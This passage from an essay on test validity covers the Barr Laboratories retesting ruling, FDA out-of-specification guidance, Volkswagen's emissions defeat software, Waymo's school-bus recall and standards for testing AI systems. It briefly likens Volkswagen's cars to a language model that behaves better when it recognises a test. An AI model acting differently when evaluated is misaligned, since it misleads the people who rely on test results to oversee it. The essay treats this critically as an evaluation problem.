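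The government argued that a single failing result should sink a batch unless the company could invalidate it. Its expert applied this even to one bad tablet in a million tested, which the judge called extreme. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the first result. Wolin accepted neither position. He required the company to look for the cause of a failing result before retesting, and made the next step depend on what it found:

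| Cause of the failing result | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the laboratory | Replace the result with a limited retest |
| No cause found | Retest more extensively and weigh the results against the product's whole record |
| A mistake or fault in manufacturing | Treat the result as genuine, since more testing can't improve the batch |

He also ruled that retesting can't go on indefinitely. A company's procedure must specify in advance when testing ends, and if the results are unsatisfactory at that point, the company must reject the batch. He left the number of retests to scientific judgement. But he cited an inspector's testimony that three passes out of four, or five out of six, are not enough to overcome an unexplained failure, while seven out of eight might be.

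Barr's rule was much less harmful than testing each batch until it passed. Suppose a batch's true strength is 89.5%, just below the limit, and the assay's typical error is one percentage point. The batch passes its first test about 31% of the time. Two retests and the averaging rule raise its chance of release to about 35%, not counting any new sample. If Barr had accepted the first passing result in up to ten tests, the chance would have been over 97%. Wolin's main objection was that Barr applied the same rule to every batch, regardless of the product's history.

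The judge's arithmetic was weaker. Barr had released a batch of a painkiller after one failing assay and two passing ones. He ordered a recall because he was not satisfied with a 66% chance that the passing results were right, but the share of tests that pass is not the probability that a batch is good. Two retest results of 99% would be much better evidence than two of 90.1%, although both make two passes out of three. BioPharm International, a trade journal, calls some of the judge's conclusions "peculiar" but agrees that repeating a test until one result passes is the most significant abuse of statistics in this kind of testing.

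### Which batches came back

The government asked the court to recall fifteen batches, and Wolin ordered the recall of twelve. Eight of these had failed both the first test and the retests, then passed when Barr took a new sample. Wolin allowed new samples only where the official test called for them or where there was evidence, not just suspicion, that the original sample was unrepresentative.

Another recalled batch, of aspirin with codeine, shows how extending a test can go wrong. In the official test for variation between tablets, analysts first measured ten tablets and could measure twenty more if the results were slightly too variable. But a tablet below 75% or above 125% of the intended strength ruled out release unless the company had firm grounds to reject that result. One of Barr's first ten tablets had only 64.8% of the intended codeine. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed,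 and released the batch.

Fifty passes in a row do not rule out a problem, because if one tablet in fifty were that weak, all fifty tests would still pass 36% of the time. The product also had a history of uneven tablets, and Barr had no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative.

Wolin spared three batches. For the first, Barr had documented the analysts' suspected errors and repeated the test with the correct standards. The second had several failing results with separate causes, but Barr had investigated each thoroughly and considered all the data. The third had failed a test that was not yet required when Barr made the batch. Neither a first failure nor a later pass was therefore enough to decide the outcome.

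The judge applied similar reasoning to Barr's use of past batch records to support claims about its manufacturing processes. A study of past batches must normally include every batch from the chosen period, and the company has to explain any gap. This prevents a company from building a good record by leaving out the failures. He also found that if a company often has to remix a powder before it passes, even the batches that passed without remixing become doubtful, because the process itself may be faulty. An AI developer that has to repair almost every new version before it passes has a similar reason to distrust the few that pass the first time.

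The ruling stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until the company completed new studies of how it made them. Barr could keep selling 15 others while it did the studies, if it retested existing batches by the court's rules. According to Pink Sheet's trade report *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, the FDA sent a summary of the decision to its district offices and wrote parts of the decision into its guide for laboratory inspectors.

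Pink Sheet reports that a later court order, negotiated between Barr and the FDA, required Barr to tell the agency about every result outside the limits unless the company had clearly documented a laboratory error. The requirement lasted for two years after the FDA approved each product's validation. Barr had to report each result within three working days of finding the cause, and no later than 30 days after the result, even if it was still investigating.

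### When a retest is legitimate

The FDA later set out its position for the whole industry in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006). The document considers it unscientific to repeat a test until it passes and then disregard the failures without scientific justification, a practice it calls "testing into compliance." Companies should set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

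When the laboratory has clearly made a mistake, the retest replaces the first result, but the company keeps the original data and records an explanation. If the company finds no mistake, it has to report all the results, passing and failing, and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch. The FDA tightened its wording in 2022 to say that a company should not attribute a failure to the laboratory unless an investigation "clearly establishes a laboratory root cause".

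The guidance is not binding, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. But the underlying regulations require a written investigation of any unexplained failure.

In the 2006 edition, the FDA gives an example in which a company might reasonably release a batch after a failure. The limits are 90% to 110%, and the first assay gives 89.5%. The company finds no laboratory error, and seven retests give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. Production records show nothing unusual, and the other tests on the batch are consistent with the retests. The company could conclude that 89.5% did not reflect the batch's true quality.

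Both the number of passes and the actual results matter here. The seven retests are within 0.3 points of one another and more than nine points above the first result, so ordinary measurement error is a poor explanation for the difference. In another of the FDA's examples, a first result of 89% is followed by 90% and 91%. Both retests pass and so does the average, but they tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Recording only passes and failures would hide the difference between these cases.

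An AI developer can't directly copy the first example, where every retest measures the same fairly uniform sample with a single true strength. When the product varies, as tablets do, an extreme result may be an accurate measurement of a bad tablet, and the FDA says companies can't use statistical outlier tests to dismiss it. A language-model agent is more like the tablets, so its occasional failures are usually genuine, and later successes don't cancel them.

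AI tests have something like laboratory errors, such as a simulator crash or a faulty grading program. If developers followed the FDA's approach, they would look for such a fault before rerunning the task and replace the original result only if they found one. They would need to check passes just as carefully.

Two other FDA rules would carry over. Analysts who know they have spoiled a test should stop and record the mistake at once, without waiting to see the result. Otherwise they could bring up the mistake only when they want to excuse a bad result. And once a company has rejected a batch, it may test it as often as it likes to find out what went wrong, because the limit on testing applies only to tests that could lead to release.

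### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Barr's retests could mislead because chance varied between them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test, so repeating it would not have exposed the problem. In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed the software, which detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software fully activated the pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

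The first public evidence against Volkswagen came from testing diesel cars on ordinary roads instead of laboratory rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and found that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the emissions limit. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same passing result. The case resembles a language model that behaves better when it recognises a test, except that Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed the cars to behave differently during tests.

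The European Union added an on-road test to the laboratory one for new car models from September 2017. It had begun preparing the test before the scandal, because many diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory even without software of this kind. At first, the on-road test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Traffic, hills and weather make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to one pattern of driving. But the rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude, so a car could pass within those ranges and pollute much more outside them.

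### A software fix for school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

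Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known problem with school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. The fault arose because an improvement to one part of the software changed how an older part behaved.

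Waymo traces the first known event to 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December the company declared a recall, which meant filing a report about the fix it had already installed. Waymo knew of twelve police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

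The report's only statement about testing the fix is that the rollout followed "successful validation". The report doesn't describe the tests, give the number of runs or the standard for passing, or state whether the validation took place in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads.

In an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA cited nineteen incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and asked whether the company had made an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said violations had continued after software updates, with five in November and another on 1 December (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*).

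The November incidents are ambiguous, because Waymo was still installing the fix for part of that month. The 1 December incident came two weeks after the rollout ended. It could mean that the fix had failed, or that the cars had a second fault that caused the same behaviour.

### A wrong answer from a person

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how a car can repeat a violation for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then asked a human remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still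 out.

The software fix was meant to stop the car from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. In January the car did wait, but it acted on a wrong answer from a human assistant. A test in which the assistant always answered correctly could not have found this failure, however often the testers repeated it. The testers would have needed to include real assistants working with the same images and time pressure as in normal service. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the incident doesn't show how many of the other violations involved an assistant.

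It also shows why Waymo and the school district could disagree about whether the fix was good enough. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the November updates had improved the cars "to a level better than human drivers" around school buses. Six vehicles illegally passed the bus on 12 January, and only one was Waymo's. If human drivers often break this law, Waymo's cars could break it less often than they do and still break it regularly. The district wanted no violations. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

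Waymo also pointed to its low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians, but a good average over all driving is weak evidence of safety in one rare situation.

### Whether the fix worked

On 9 November 2026, about a year after the rollout, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

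The fix may have had an effect even though most incidents came after it. Cars drove with the fault for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the eight school months that followed. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by over 60%. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how often they passed one illegally.

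Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But citations miss some violations because the police don't see them all. The first event in the recall report led to no citation, and Waymo found it by monitoring its own cars. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, when fewer school buses run. The record would be more convincing if Waymo published the number of stopped school buses its cars had encountered since March, along with every violation that it or the school districts had found.

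The case is better evidence of the limits of a repair than of the limits of simulation. A developer can correctly identify and remove one cause of a failure and pass a test for it while other causes remain. Littlewood and Wright would have given the repaired system no credit for the removed fault. Their rule doesn't depend on engineers having found every cause, though it seems harsh when they understand the fault as well as Waymo's did.

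### Rules for testing AI systems

The FDA's limit on retests is unusually direct. Rules for AI systems more often govern which data developers may use for a test or what they must show about a simulator.

Australia's government has a technical standard for AI systems used by its agencies. Its testing section, *Evaluate*, distinguishes informal testing from formal testing, in which an agency evaluates a fixed version of the system and decides whether to deploy it. It also warns that a small change to an AI system can have large effects, so developers need to recheck existing behaviour more thoroughly than with ordinary software. Waymo's August release is an example of the problem.

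Under *Statement 26* of the standard, agencies must keep formal test data separate from development data and give testers and developers some independence from each other. They must also define what counts as a pass. Because an AI system can give different results on the same case, this may involve running the case several times and setting a threshold.

These requirements address two causes of misleading passes: tuning on the test data and relying on a single lucky run. But Statement 26 sets no maximum number of formal tests. An agency could fail a formal test, repair the system and retest it on the same formal data, which would no longer be held out. A cap like the FDA's, or a requirement to use new data after each failure, would close this gap.

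On simulation, the standard uses "should" instead of "must". Agencies should use an appropriate mix of virtual and real-world tests. They should document the assumptions behind a virtual environment and how its results correlate with the real world. They should also document how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases. This would help a reader find a reality gap, but the standard sets no minimum for the correlation, so an agency could follow the recommendation with a poor simulator if it documented it thoroughly.

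The European Union requires more in Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must show that its simulation tools are credible for that purpose, including their accuracy, the soundness of their data and calculations, and the competence of the people using them. It must also choose measures for comparing the vehicle's performance in virtual tests and in the real world. The approving authority therefore judges the simulator as well as the score. This is closer to the paired experiments on robots and small cars, although a simulator that is accurate in the cases compared may still be wrong in others.

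ISO/IEC (2025), the final draft of international technical specification 42119-3, has a wider scope. It covers mathematical proof, simulation and other ways of checking AI systems. The draft went to a vote in July 2025 but was sent back to the committee in October, still unpublished.

The draft recommends simulation for physical systems with AI components, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. It also suggests that developers keep changing the simulated surroundings so that the system doesn't become fitted to one scenario. This helps prevent one kind of overfitting, but it doesn't correct a fault that all the scenarios share. For example, the robots that slid along Habitat's walls could have done so in any number of simulated rooms.

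The FDA's distinction would help developers who follow the draft's advice. They could run as many simulations as they like to improve a system, then commit to the version, the cases and the maximum number of attempts before the test that determines whether it is released.
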